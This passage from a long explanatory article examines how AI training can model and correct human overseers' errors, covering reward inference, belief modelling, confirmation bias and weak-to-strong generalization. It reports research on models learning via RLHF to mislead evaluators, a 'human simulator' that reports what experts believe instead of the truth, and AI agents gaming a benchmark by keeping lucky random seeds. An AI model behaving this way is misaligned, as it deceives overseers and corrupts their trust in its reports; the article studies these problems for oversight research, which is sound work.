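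The theorem also covers only what people do, and there are other kinds of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want the money and think her cards are better, or she may want Bob to win and think his cards are better because of how he is behaving. She calls in both cases, but anyone who could follow her reasoning could tell them apart. One can ask overseers why they chose a reply, show them controlled pairs, or see whether they still choose the longer reply when they have more time.

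If overseers say that length shouldn't count, and favour longer answers only when they are in a hurry, most of us would call that preference a bias. Calling it a bias assumes that considered judgments have more authority than hurried ones. This assumption is modest, but it can fail, because people's accounts of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

### Learning a bias from tasks with known goals

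Another approach is to observe people in tasks where we already know what they want. We can then learn their biases from how they depart from the best course of action, and use those biases to interpret their behaviour elsewhere. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people, called demonstrators, who moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty.

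Some demonstrators gave in to nearby temptations, or took detours to avoid them. Others looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping onto the wrong square. There were 12 types in all, including an unbiased type and a version of each type that also acted partly at random. A neural network used 7,000 grids with known rewards to learn how each demonstrator planned, then inferred the rewards of 1,000 other grids. The score is the reward an ideal planner would collect by relying on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

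| Method | Average of 12 demonstrators | Unbiased | Unbiased but partly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Assume random slips only | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Learn biases from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Learn biases and rewards together, starting from perfect planning | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Learn both with no starting assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
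| Exact planner, assuming perfect planning | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming a fixed model. Knowing some of the rewards helped only slightly more than initially assuming that people plan well.

With no starting assumption, the network learned almost nothing about the demonstrator's goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. Yet on new grids with the same rewards, it predicted 72.4% of the unbiased demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started by assuming perfect planning. A developer who chose between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the version that was less useful for learning the goals.

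The bottom row replaces the neural network with an exact planner. For the unbiased demonstrator, this raised the score from about 87 to 98, and Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's imprecision lowered scores by more than learning the biases raised them. That holds for all the demonstrators without randomness, since the exact planner scored at least 87.5 on each of them despite ignoring their biases. But it did very badly on some of the partly random demonstrators, so its average was lower than that of either successful learning method.

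The simulated biases were also fairly harmless. Shah and colleagues suspect that the assumption of perfect planning works as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square. An overseer who approves a program with a security hole is more like a demonstrator who stops on the wrong square.

The method depends on people having the same biases in tasks with known goals as in tasks with unknown goals. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb in different kinds of task. The assumption is especially doubtful for oversight if the tasks with known answers are the easy ones.

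A bias can even help a modeller infer what a person values, provided the modeller understands it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person choosing between two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one is larger.

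### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Any model of a person will be wrong somewhere. In *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans list ways such errors lead to false conclusions about what people want. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it works, have picked up the wrong bottle or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different goal.

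Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to write a tedious paper and finishes it on the last day. A rational person would have written it on the first day or not at all, so after six days a model that assumes rationality with some random noise assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. When she writes it, the model treats everything she did as noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started. A model that allows for people giving too much weight to the present never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

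A wrong model may be hard to notice. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the real goal but has a few small errors about how the person pursues it could easily do worse.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one about how much damage a small error in the human model can do. They measure the error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

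The discouraging result concerns actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. However small the allowed divergence between the model and the person, there is a possible person within that limit for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its maximum. The proof changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. This hardly affects the overall divergence, but the inference relies entirely on those actions. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such a person is contrived, since they would be likely to turn the wheel to one precise angle and very unlikely to choose the angles beside it. The construction also doesn't carry over directly to a choice between two replies.

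The encouraging result assumes that the probabilities respond smoothly to the reward. Roughly speaking, raising the reward of chocolate should never make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition, with a constant *c* that measures how strongly choices respond,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence.

Suppose two replies are equally good, but overseers choose the longer one 57% of the time and the model predicts 50%. The divergence is about 0.01. If choices are never far from even, *c* is about 0.25, so the squared error is at most 0.08 and the inferred gap in reward is wrong by at most about 0.28. The actual error is also 0.28, because a reply needs a reward gap of that size to win 57% of comparisons. If some choices are as lopsided as 95 to 5, *c* falls to about 0.05 and the limit on the error rises to 0.63.

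In simulations and with some human data, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward. This is encouraging for efforts to improve such models gradually. But the guarantee is hard to use, because calculating the divergence requires knowing the true reward. In the example, only someone who already knows that the replies are equally good can tell that 50% was the wrong prediction. A modeller who believes that length is part of quality would predict 57% and find no error. A small error in the reward can also become a large one when training exploits it.

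### Reading feedback through the overseer's beliefs

Overseers with sound values sometimes judge wrongly because they are mistaken about the facts. In one experiment, an AI controlled a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding it. Their approval still showed that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

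Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, build a theory on this observation. They assume that an overseer thinks in terms of features, such as "grasps the ball", and gives each feature *f* a positive or negative weight *r<sub>f</sub>*. If *t<sub>f</sub>* is how strongly the feature is present in the AI's behaviour, the true value of the behaviour is

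Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *t<sub>f</sub> r<sub>f</sub>*.

The overseer doesn't see *t<sub>f</sub>*, only some evidence about it, and forms a belief *e<sub>f</sub>* about how strongly the feature is present. The score they give is therefore

Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *e<sub>f</sub> r<sub>f</sub>*.

Someone who knows the overseer's beliefs can infer the weights from the scores, then apply those weights to what the AI actually did.

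Lang and Forré illustrate this with an overseer who scores five programs. The table gives what the overseer believes about each.

| Program | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These beliefs are correct except that program 5 also has a vulnerability, which the overseer missed. Suppose a program gets 2 points for being valid and loses 5 for having a vulnerability. The overseer gives program 5 a score of 2 and program 1 a score of −3. Ordinary training fits these scores to the programs' actual features. Since programs 1 and 5 have the same features, it would give both the average score, −0.5, and so deduct only 2.5 points for a vulnerability. A learner given the overseer's beliefs would get the correct deduction, 5 points, from the difference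 between the two scores. It would then give program 5 the correct score of −3, although the overseer had approved of it.

Without program 1, the overseer does not believe that any of the programs has a vulnerability, so the scores contain no information about how much a vulnerability lowers a program's value. A reward function that favours vulnerabilities would fit the scores perfectly. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It consists of all the changes to the weights that would leave every score the same but alter the value of something the AI might do.

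The ambiguity disappears if the feature strengths of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the overseer's beliefs about the examples. In practice, the overseer has to recognise each kind of problem at least some of the time. Without other information about the overseer's values, the method can correct for a flaw that the overseer usually misses, but not for one that the overseer always mistakes for sound design.

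Nobody knows an overseer's beliefs in this much detail, or even the full list of features, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. They say one belief model "covers" another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the other allows. The modeller then needs only a model broad enough to cover the true one. If this broader model leaves no ambiguity, any weights in it that match the scores also give the correct values.

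For example, a modeller might list two kinds of vulnerability separately when the overseer thinks of them as one. The finer list covers the overseer's, because the modeller can give both kinds the same weight. But the overseer must then recognise examples of each kind, unless the modeller assumes that the weights are equal. A broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the one it covers, and often more.

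Lang and Forré suggest finding such a model by using the internal activity of a large language model as the list of features. One copy would read what the AI did. Another would imitate the overseer's understanding, perhaps because it is told to think like a typical human evaluator or because it is an earlier, less capable version. The developers would learn weights that predict the overseer's scores from the imitating copy's activity, then apply those weights to the first copy's activity. Lang and Forré have not tested the proposal, and they call the imitation its most speculative part. A model that talks like a person who missed the vulnerability may still represent the vulnerability internally.

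The theory also assumes that overseers' values are sound. If an overseer gives points for length and correctly sees that a reply is long, the method will identify length as valuable.

### Confirmation bias

A specific bias that psychologists have named might be easier to model than human error in general. Gemalmaz and Yin (2021), in *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, modelled confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They asked people to sort statements about gun control into facts and opinions. People tend to call a statement factual if it suits their politics.

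In their model, annotator *j* has a political position *c<sub>j</sub>* between 0 and 1, and statement *i* has a position *s<sub>i</sub>* on the same scale. The annotator calls the statement factual with probability

exp(−*a*[(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*)(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *c<sub>j</sub>*)² + *p<sub>j</sub>z<sub>i</sub>*]),

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for an opinion and 0 for a fact. The number *p<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for someone without confirmation bias and 0 for someone who considers only politics, and *a* governs how reluctant everyone is to say "factual". With *a* at 2 and *p<sub>j</sub>* at 0.5, an annotator at one end of the scale always accepts facts from their own side as factual. They accept facts from the far side 37% of the time, which is exactly how often they accept opinions from their own. The EM algorithm estimates all these numbers from the labels alone.

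Gemalmaz and Yin tested the model on 12 statements labelled by 110 Mechanical Turk workers. Its inferred labels were almost always more accurate than those of seven other methods, including the majority vote and GLAD. With only 12 statements, though, getting one more right or wrong changes accuracy by more than eight percentage points. The bias was also weak. Over all 12 statements, the correlation between workers' politics and the direction of their mistakes was −0.09, which could easily be chance. The correlation was stronger on the hardest statements, between −0.18 and −0.26.

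In simulations, the method helped most when annotators' politics varied widely or split into opposing camps. When most of them had similar views, it did no better than the best existing methods. Comparing annotators exposes opposing biases but not a bias they all share.

Overseers of a capable AI may well share a mistaken belief, because they all see the same answer and have reason to trust it. To study this situation, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, then saw an answer from GPT-4 and gave a new estimate. They knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was right on 75% of the questions. They then spent about 20 minutes checking the answer online and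 gave a final estimate. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to check.

Participants given the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without them were right 74% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who accepted every answer from the model would have scored 75%. Participants' odds on the correct answer roughly tripled between their first and last estimates, but after their research they were also more confident in the model's answer when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right.

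GPT-4's suggestions may not have helped because they were poor. Experts looked at the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The same researchers also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot than those who answered incorrectly. This suggests that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. This strategy scores well, but it provides no oversight once the model knows more than the person on every question.

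Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias. The overseers must have weighed the evidence incorrectly, because people who weigh it correctly lose confidence in wrong answers on average. Suppose they start out 75% sure that an answer is right and can find the mistake in a fifth of wrong answers. When they find no mistake, their confidence should rise only to 79%. When they find one, it should drop to zero, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall to 63%.

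But people may instead overestimate how often they find mistakes, which would explain the result without any favouritism towards the model. Suppose they believe they would find nine mistakes out of ten, when they really find two. Finding nothing then raises their confidence in an answer to 97%, and their average confidence in wrong answers rises to 77%. Some participants' comments fit this account. One wrote that no information had specifically contradicted the model's answer, so the only possible conclusion was that it was right.

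The two explanations call for different error models. Someone with confirmation bias misreads the evidence they find, so a modeller should discount their reading of it. Someone who overestimates how well they searched reads the evidence correctly, so the modeller should discount only their failure to find evidence. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could ask participants how likely they were to have noticed a mistake, then compare their answers with how often they noticed one.

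## What a stronger learner takes over from its overseers

The freelancers in that experiment were checking a model that was right about as often as they were. A model with much more knowledge than its overseers poses a different problem, because it starts training with knowledge that their labels don't contain. That knowledge could help it avoid learning their mistakes, or help it predict those mistakes more exactly.

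Testing what a stronger learner takes over from human overseers is hard, because researchers need correct answers to questions the overseers get wrong. OpenAI's 2023 study of weak-to-strong generalization therefore used small language models as the overseers and larger ones as the learners.

### Small models in place of people

The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on the correct answers to half of a dataset. This model is the weak supervisor.
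2. Have it label the other half, and train a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (larger model with correct answers − supervisor).

In one test, an old image classifier was right on 56.6% of pictures. A stronger vision model scored 64.2% after training on the old classifier's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones. Training on the old classifier's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points, or 42% of the gap, between the old classifier and the stronger model trained on correct labels.

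The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, all yes-or-no questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss" raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the largest student |
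| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% where the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Further pretraining on the chat replies added 10 to 20 points |

Student models beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the gain was smallest in reward modelling, the task that matters most for RLHF. The chain of models helped with chess but not with reward modelling.

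The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its supervisor. Ordinary training pulls the student's prediction towards the supervisor's label, while the confidence loss pulls it towards a weighted average of that label and the student's own current prediction rounded to yes or no (1 or 0). For the largest students, the final weight on their own answer is 0.75. If the supervisor gives an item a 0.8 probability of being good and the student leans towards "bad", the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training reinforces the student's disagreement. The weight on the student's answer rises from zero over the first fifth of training, so that the student can first learn from the supervisor's labels what question it is answering.

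### How closely the students copied

A student that learned the truth perfectly would agree with a 75% accurate supervisor on 75% of yes-or-no questions. Under ordinary training, OpenAI's students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have learned some of the errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping each run at its best point would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on the language tasks and 5 on the reward models, but finding that point requires the correct answers.

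Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging if it reflects a general tendency to learn the truth. It may instead be because one model's mistakes are hard for another to learn from limited data.

Several experiments in the same paper support the second explanation. In one, the researchers built supervisors of equal accuracy whose errors were either random or easy for the student to predict. Students did much better than their supervisors when the errors were random, but hardly better when they were predictable. In another, every question ended with a sentence giving the supervisor's opinion, so that copying it took no skill. Ordinary training recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. The confidence loss recovered about 5%, compared with about 80%.

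OpenAI warns that human overseers may be closer to this last case than to the main experiments. Training on human writing gives language models detailed information about what people believe and where they go wrong, but not about a small model's mistakes. The main results may also be too optimistic because pretraining text contains human answers to many of the test questions, whereas nobody will have written down the answers to questions beyond human ability. The image experiment avoids this second problem because the student had never trained on class labels, and the student still recovered 42% of the gap.

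### Better scores since 2023

Later methods recover much more of the gap. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each of its labels was right. They then trained the student only on the labels the network rated most likely to be right. In one test, the supervisor answered 52.6% of multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly. A student about 20 times its size scored 87.1% after training on the selected labels, and 87.0% after training on the same number of correct labels.

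Much of that success came from the student itself, which scored 79.4% before any of this training and so, by OpenAI's measure, had already recovered 78% of the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student's score, and by that standard training on randomly chosen weak labels recovered 87%. The choice of starting point can matter a great deal, because some of OpenAI's chess students did worse after training on a very weak supervisor's labels than with no training on puzzles.

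On chess, one student beat the same model trained on correct answers, by 44.1% to 39.9%. About 95% of the labels it learned from were correct. When the researchers replaced the other 5% with the official answers, it scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage must have come from the filter's choice of puzzles, which tended to be easier. A second family of models still fell well short, scoring 41.5% against 54.5% with correct answers.

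The filter is an error model for a single annotator, with an error rate that can differ for every item. Labels alone can't identify such a model, as an earlier section explained, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues also had correct answers from a different set of questions. Their filter worked on new questions in the same format but got worse when the format changed. It uses the supervisor's internal activity, so applying it to people would require a different input. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

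In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat comparisons, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents working in parallel recovered 97% within five days. However, the agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring against the correct answers, and some exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping those that happened to score best. Developers overseeing a model on questions they can't answer wouldn't have such scores.

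### Why a student drops some errors and keeps others

Several theories explain how a student can outperform the labels it learns from. Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan proposed an early one in 2024. In their theory, as the 2025 paper *From Linear to Nonlinear* describes it, the student cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. Also in 2024, Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur related the size of the improvement to how badly the student fits the labels.

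The example of 1,000 items shows how this works. Score a good item 1 and a bad one 0. With plenty of labels, the overseers' average scores are 0.9 for the 450 good items, 0.7 for the 100 subtly bad ones and 0.1 for the 450 plainly bad ones. The mean squared error of these averages is

(450 × 0.1² + 100 × 0.7² + 450 × 0.1²) / 1,000 = 0.058.

A learner trained to minimise squared error outputs the average label for each group of items that it can tell apart. Here are three learners that differ only in which groups those are:

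| Groups the learner can tell apart | Its squared error | Its squared distance from the overseers' averages | Items classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-looking (good or subtly bad) and plainly bad | 0.087 | 0.003 | 900 |
| Good and bad | 0.029 | 0.029 | 1,000 |
| Good, subtly bad and plainly bad | 0.058 | 0 | 900 |

The learner in the middle row can't represent the overseers' special leniency towards subtly bad items. It improves on the overseers by 0.029, which is exactly its distance from their labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that the improvement equals this distance for any learner that fits its labels by least squares within a fixed linear family of functions, provided the family includes the true function.

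That proviso doesn't hold in the top row. The learner there can't distinguish good items from subtly bad ones, so it would have a squared error of 0.082 even with perfect labels, and it ends up worse than the overseers.

A student can also fail to pick up an error that it is capable of learning. Behrad Moniri and Hamed Hassani showed in 2025 how regularization, which penalises complicated solutions, can have this effect. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping as another explanation in the literature. Both explanations fit the pattern in OpenAI's training runs, where students learned the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later.

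However, regularization can make a student more accurate when its supervisor is less accurate. Li and Cai give the example of a student that always shrinks its labels by half. If the true score is 1, the student learns 0.5 from an accurate supervisor, but learns the correct score from a supervisor who exaggerates and gives 2.

### Knowing the truth and knowing the overseer

The learners in the table become more capable from top to bottom. The first improvement removes all the classification errors, but the second brings back as many as there were at the start, because the learner in the bottom row can also recognise the items on which overseers are lenient.

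So a capable learner's knowledge of the subject can help it avoid its overseers' errors, while its knowledge of people can help it reproduce them. Which effect is stronger depends on details that the table leaves out, such as how much data there is and which patterns are easiest to learn. In OpenAI's experiments, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less, but pretraining had taught these students little about their supervisors, so the results don't establish that the trend would continue with human overseers.

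Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the worst case in 2022, under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose developers train a model to answer questions such as "Is this program safe to run?" using answers from human experts. The model can do well by reporting whether the program is safe, or by predicting what an expert who examined the program would believe and reporting that instead. OpenAI calls a model that does the second a "human simulator".

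The simulator and the honest reporter give the same answers on programs that experts judge correctly. On programs that fool experts, only the simulator matches the training labels, so training favours it. The model may still represent the hidden flaw internally, since it has to understand a program fairly well to predict how people will misread it, but training doesn't reward it for reporting the flaw.

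An error model gives a network a separate place to simulate its overseers' errors, but the labels don't determine whether the network uses it that way. A network with a crowd layer could put its knowledge of how people go wrong in the annotators' layers and keep its main output honest, or it could put the overseers' shared belief in the main output.

### The value of a supervisor to a particular student

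If a student drops some errors and keeps others, counting a supervisor's errors is a poor way to tell how useful its labels are. Li and Cai work this out for several supervisors whose scores the developer mixes before training. Let *e<sub>j</sub>* be the pattern of supervisor *j*'s errors over all items, and *w<sub>j</sub>* its weight in the mix, with weights that add up to 1. For a student that fits its labels by least squares, the mean squared error is

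*A* + ‖*P*(Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>e<sub>j</sub>*)‖².

Here *P* keeps only the part of an error pattern that the student can represent. The double bars with the square mean the average squared size over items, and *A* is the error the student would make even with correct labels.

In the simplest case, the supervisors' errors consist of two independent patterns, and the student can represent only one of them. The larger pattern has an average squared size of 4 and the smaller 1, so the supervisors' own error is 5 whichever pattern the student can represent. If *A* is 2 and the student can represent only the smaller pattern, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is better than the supervisors'. If it can represent only the larger one, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse.

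A less accurate supervisor can therefore be the better teacher. In another of Li and Cai's examples, one supervisor has a squared error of 2, half of which the student can represent. A second has a squared error of 4, none of which the student can represent. The most accurate mix of the two leaves out the second supervisor, but the student learns best from the second alone. The same could hold for human overseers. Suppose one mislabels 20% of items at random and another mislabels 10%, all of a recognisable kind. A capable learner with enough data would copy the second overseer's mistakes but not the first's.

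This limits what even a perfect error model can contribute. Suppose it gave the exact size of every supervisor's errors and the exact correlation between each pair. Li and Cai prove that the student's error could still be anywhere between *A* and *A* plus the error of the mix, if the supervisors' errors are free to fall inside or outside what the student can represent. Weights that minimise the error of the mix can leave the student with many times more avoidable error than the best weights would.

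### Two worlds with the same labels

One might hope to find the best weights by training many students and comparing them. Li and Cai construct a case in which no amount of unlabelled data would help. Each item has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability and independently of the others. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. Two supervisors give the scores

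2*u* + *z* + *v* and −2*u* + *z* − *v*.

The true score is ½*u* + *v* in one world and −½*u* − *v* in the other. The items, the supervisors' scores and any student trained on them are identical in both worlds.

If the first supervisor has weight *t* and the second 1 − *t*, the student learns (4*t* − 2)*u* + *z*. In the first world, the best student's coefficient of *u* is ½, so the best weights are 5/8 for the first supervisor and 3/8 for the second. In the second world, the coefficient is −½ and the weights are swapped.

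Whether to train a student at all also depends on which world we are in. Compared with using the first supervisor's scores directly, training a student on that supervisor alone raises the squared error by 1 in the first world and lowers it by 3 in the second. Without trusted labels, the safest choice is to weight the supervisors equally, which adds ¼ to the squared error in either world.

Disagreement between overseers reveals only how their errors differ. If two overseers score a program 7 and 5, the true score may be 6, with one a point too high and the other a point too low. It may also be 3, with both too high, by four points and two. The scores differ by 2 in either case, because any error the overseers share cancels out. That shared error still affects how the two scores should be weighted. An equal average is exactly right if the true score is 6, but if it is 3, the second overseer's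 score alone is more accurate than any average of the two.

### What trusted labels can settle

Trusted labels close the gap, and choosing the weights takes fewer of them than one might expect. With *m* supervisors, only *m* − 1 numbers are missing, however large the student is. Li and Cai show that *n* randomly chosen trusted labels are enough to bring the expected extra error, compared with the best weights, down to at most

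*v*²(*m* − 1)/*n*,

where *v*² is an upper limit on the average squared size of the trusted scores (or of what remains after subtracting a starting guess). With five supervisors, *v*² = 1 and 400 trusted labels, the extra error is at most 0.01. In the worst case no method can do better than a constant multiple of this rate.

An assumption like Dawid-Skene's would reduce the extra error further. If there are at least three supervisors, and each one's error is uncorrelated with what the student would learn from any of the others, the supervisors' scores determine everything needed to choose the weights except one common scale factor. The trusted labels are then needed only to estimate that factor, so the extra error no longer grows with the number of supervisors. Ordinary independence between supervisors doesn't guarantee this condition, and unlabelled data can't confirm it.

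The trusted labels choose the best mix, but the best mix may still be bad. If every overseer shares a false belief that the student can represent, any average of their scores passes it on. At some point it is better to train the student on the trusted labels directly. In Li and Cai's idealised model, that point comes at roughly

σ²(*D* − *d*)/*R*

trusted labels, where σ² is the noise in those labels, *D* is roughly the number of patterns the student has to learn, *d* is the number of missing facts about the supervisors and *R* is the avoidable error that remains in the best mix. If σ² is 1, *D* is 500, *d* is 4 and *R* is 0.25, it comes at about 2,000 labels. For a task with many more patterns to learn, weak overseers stay useful for longer.

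These results apply to squared error and to students that are linear in their labels, such as a single new layer on top of a frozen network. Fine-tuning a whole language model fits this description only approximately, and a choice between two replies isn't a numerical score. The experiments all use artificial data. In one set of simulated supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all patterns and 0.34 when they were concentrated in some. Li and Cai leave open whether accuracy and value are as loosely correlated for real supervisors. The warning about shared errors holds without these restrictions, because adding the same amount to every error and subtracting it from the truth leaves the labels unchanged, whatever kind of student learns from them.

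### Error rates that move during training

So far the overseers' errors have stayed fixed while the student learned from them, but in RLHF they can change during training. Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training a model on human approval raised evaluators' false-positive rate, the rate at which they accept wrong answers, by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task. The evaluators worked under time limits, but most people who label data do too.

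An error model fitted before training describes how people judge the old outputs. Suppose overseers reject 10% of good programs and pass 40% of bad ones, and the developers correct for exactly these rates. Training then produces more persuasive programs, and overseers pass 60% of the bad ones. A batch in which every program is bad gets 60% approval, which the correction converts into

(0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.4) = 0.4.

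The developers would conclude that 40% of the programs were good. The correction would also reward the learner for producing programs that persuade people more often than the old error rates predict. Refitting the error model on new votes alone doesn't solve this, because a rise in approval could mean better programs or more persuasive ones.

### What an error model adds

The confidence loss and an error model correct labels in different ways. The confidence loss uses the student's own prediction, regardless of who supplied the label. Suppose the student gives an item a 0.2 chance of being good, so its answer is "bad", and an overseer labels the item good. With a weight of 0.75 on the student's answer, the confidence loss sets a target of 0.25 for any overseer.

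An error model distinguishes between them. The generalist from the first section calls 90% of good items and 70% of subtly bad ones good, so a "good" label from the generalist raises the probability that an item is good only from 0.2 to 0.24. The specialist calls 95% of good items and 5% of bad ones good, so the same label raises it to 0.83. When overseers differ this much, the confidence loss discards the most valuable labels.

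One method found by Wen and colleagues' agents combines the two ideas. It asks the strong model for its preference between two replies, using several differently worded prompts. It then fits an error model in which the supervisor's error rates depend on features such as how confident the supervisor is and whether the strong model agrees. Bayes' rule combines the strong model's preferences and the error model into a probability for each label. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method uses the student's predictions to refit the error model for another round.

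Modelling the supervisor's errors recovered 78% of the gap on the chat comparisons. Another of the agents' methods uses the strong model's internal activity and rewards the model for giving consistent answers when the two replies swap places. It recovered 93% without an explicit model of the supervisor's error rates, so modelling the errors was useful but not essential. When the researchers tried the error-model method on production data with a much larger model, it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They think the strong model's own preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and suspect that better prompting would have brought out stronger ones.

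That failure suggests that the correction comes from the student's own predictions. With one supervisor and no trusted labels, an error model can adjust how much weight each of the supervisor's labels gets, but it needs another prediction to compare with the label, and only the student's is available. That prediction adds little if it is uncertain, and it reinforces people's shared mistakes if the student has learned to predict what people believe.

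*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong* (2025), by Ziyun Cui, Ziyang Zhang and colleagues, uses a group of weak models as supervisors to imitate the variety of human judgment, and estimates from their labels how confident the student's target should be. Like any way of combining annotators, this should help where the supervisors make different mistakes but not where they all make the same one.

An error model is most useful when overseers differ in competence, or when trusted labels are available to measure their errors on the learner's current outputs. The confidence loss is more useful when the learner has good reason to disagree with its overseers and nobody knows which labels are wrong. When human overseers share a mistake that a capable model can predict, the closest evidence comes from an experiment in which OpenAI wrote the supervisor's opinion into every question. The confidence loss recovered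 about 5% of the gap there, and nobody has yet shown that an error model would do better.

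## Checking an error model against trusted answers

Trusted labels can resolve questions that votes cannot, but they take a lot of expert time. If a specialist needs a day to decide whether one program is secure, 600 trusted labels would take that person more than two years. A project therefore has to choose what to use them for: screening annotators, determining parts of the error model, checking whether overseers make the same mistakes, or measuring how often the trained learner is wrong.

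The same labels can serve the first three purposes, but measuring the learner requires fresh ones. Suppose developers train 20 versions of a learner, each right 80% of the time but on different items, and keep the one that scores best on 400 trusted labels. On average, luck alone would raise the chosen version's score to nearly 84%.

### Screening annotators

Asking a worker more control questions gives a better estimate of the worker's accuracy but leaves fewer answers for real items. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied this trade-off for numerical estimates, such as prices, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) gives the resulting rule of thumb that, if a worker is scored only on control questions, the number of control questions should be about the square root of the number of labels the worker supplies.

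For a worker who supplies 400 labels, that means 20 control questions. On yes-or-no questions, a pass mark of 14 would let through 6% of workers who guess at random and reject 9% of workers who are right 80% of the time. Twenty questions are therefore enough to remove most guessers, but not to reliably distinguish an accuracy of 80% from one of 70%. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* also warns against using a small pool of control questions, because workers come to recognise them.

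The choice of questions matters as much as their number. People tend to pick control questions with obvious answers, which the generalist and the specialist from the first section would both answer correctly. Ten subtly bad programs would show the difference between them, because the generalist would catch about three and the specialist nine or ten.

### What known answers added in experiments

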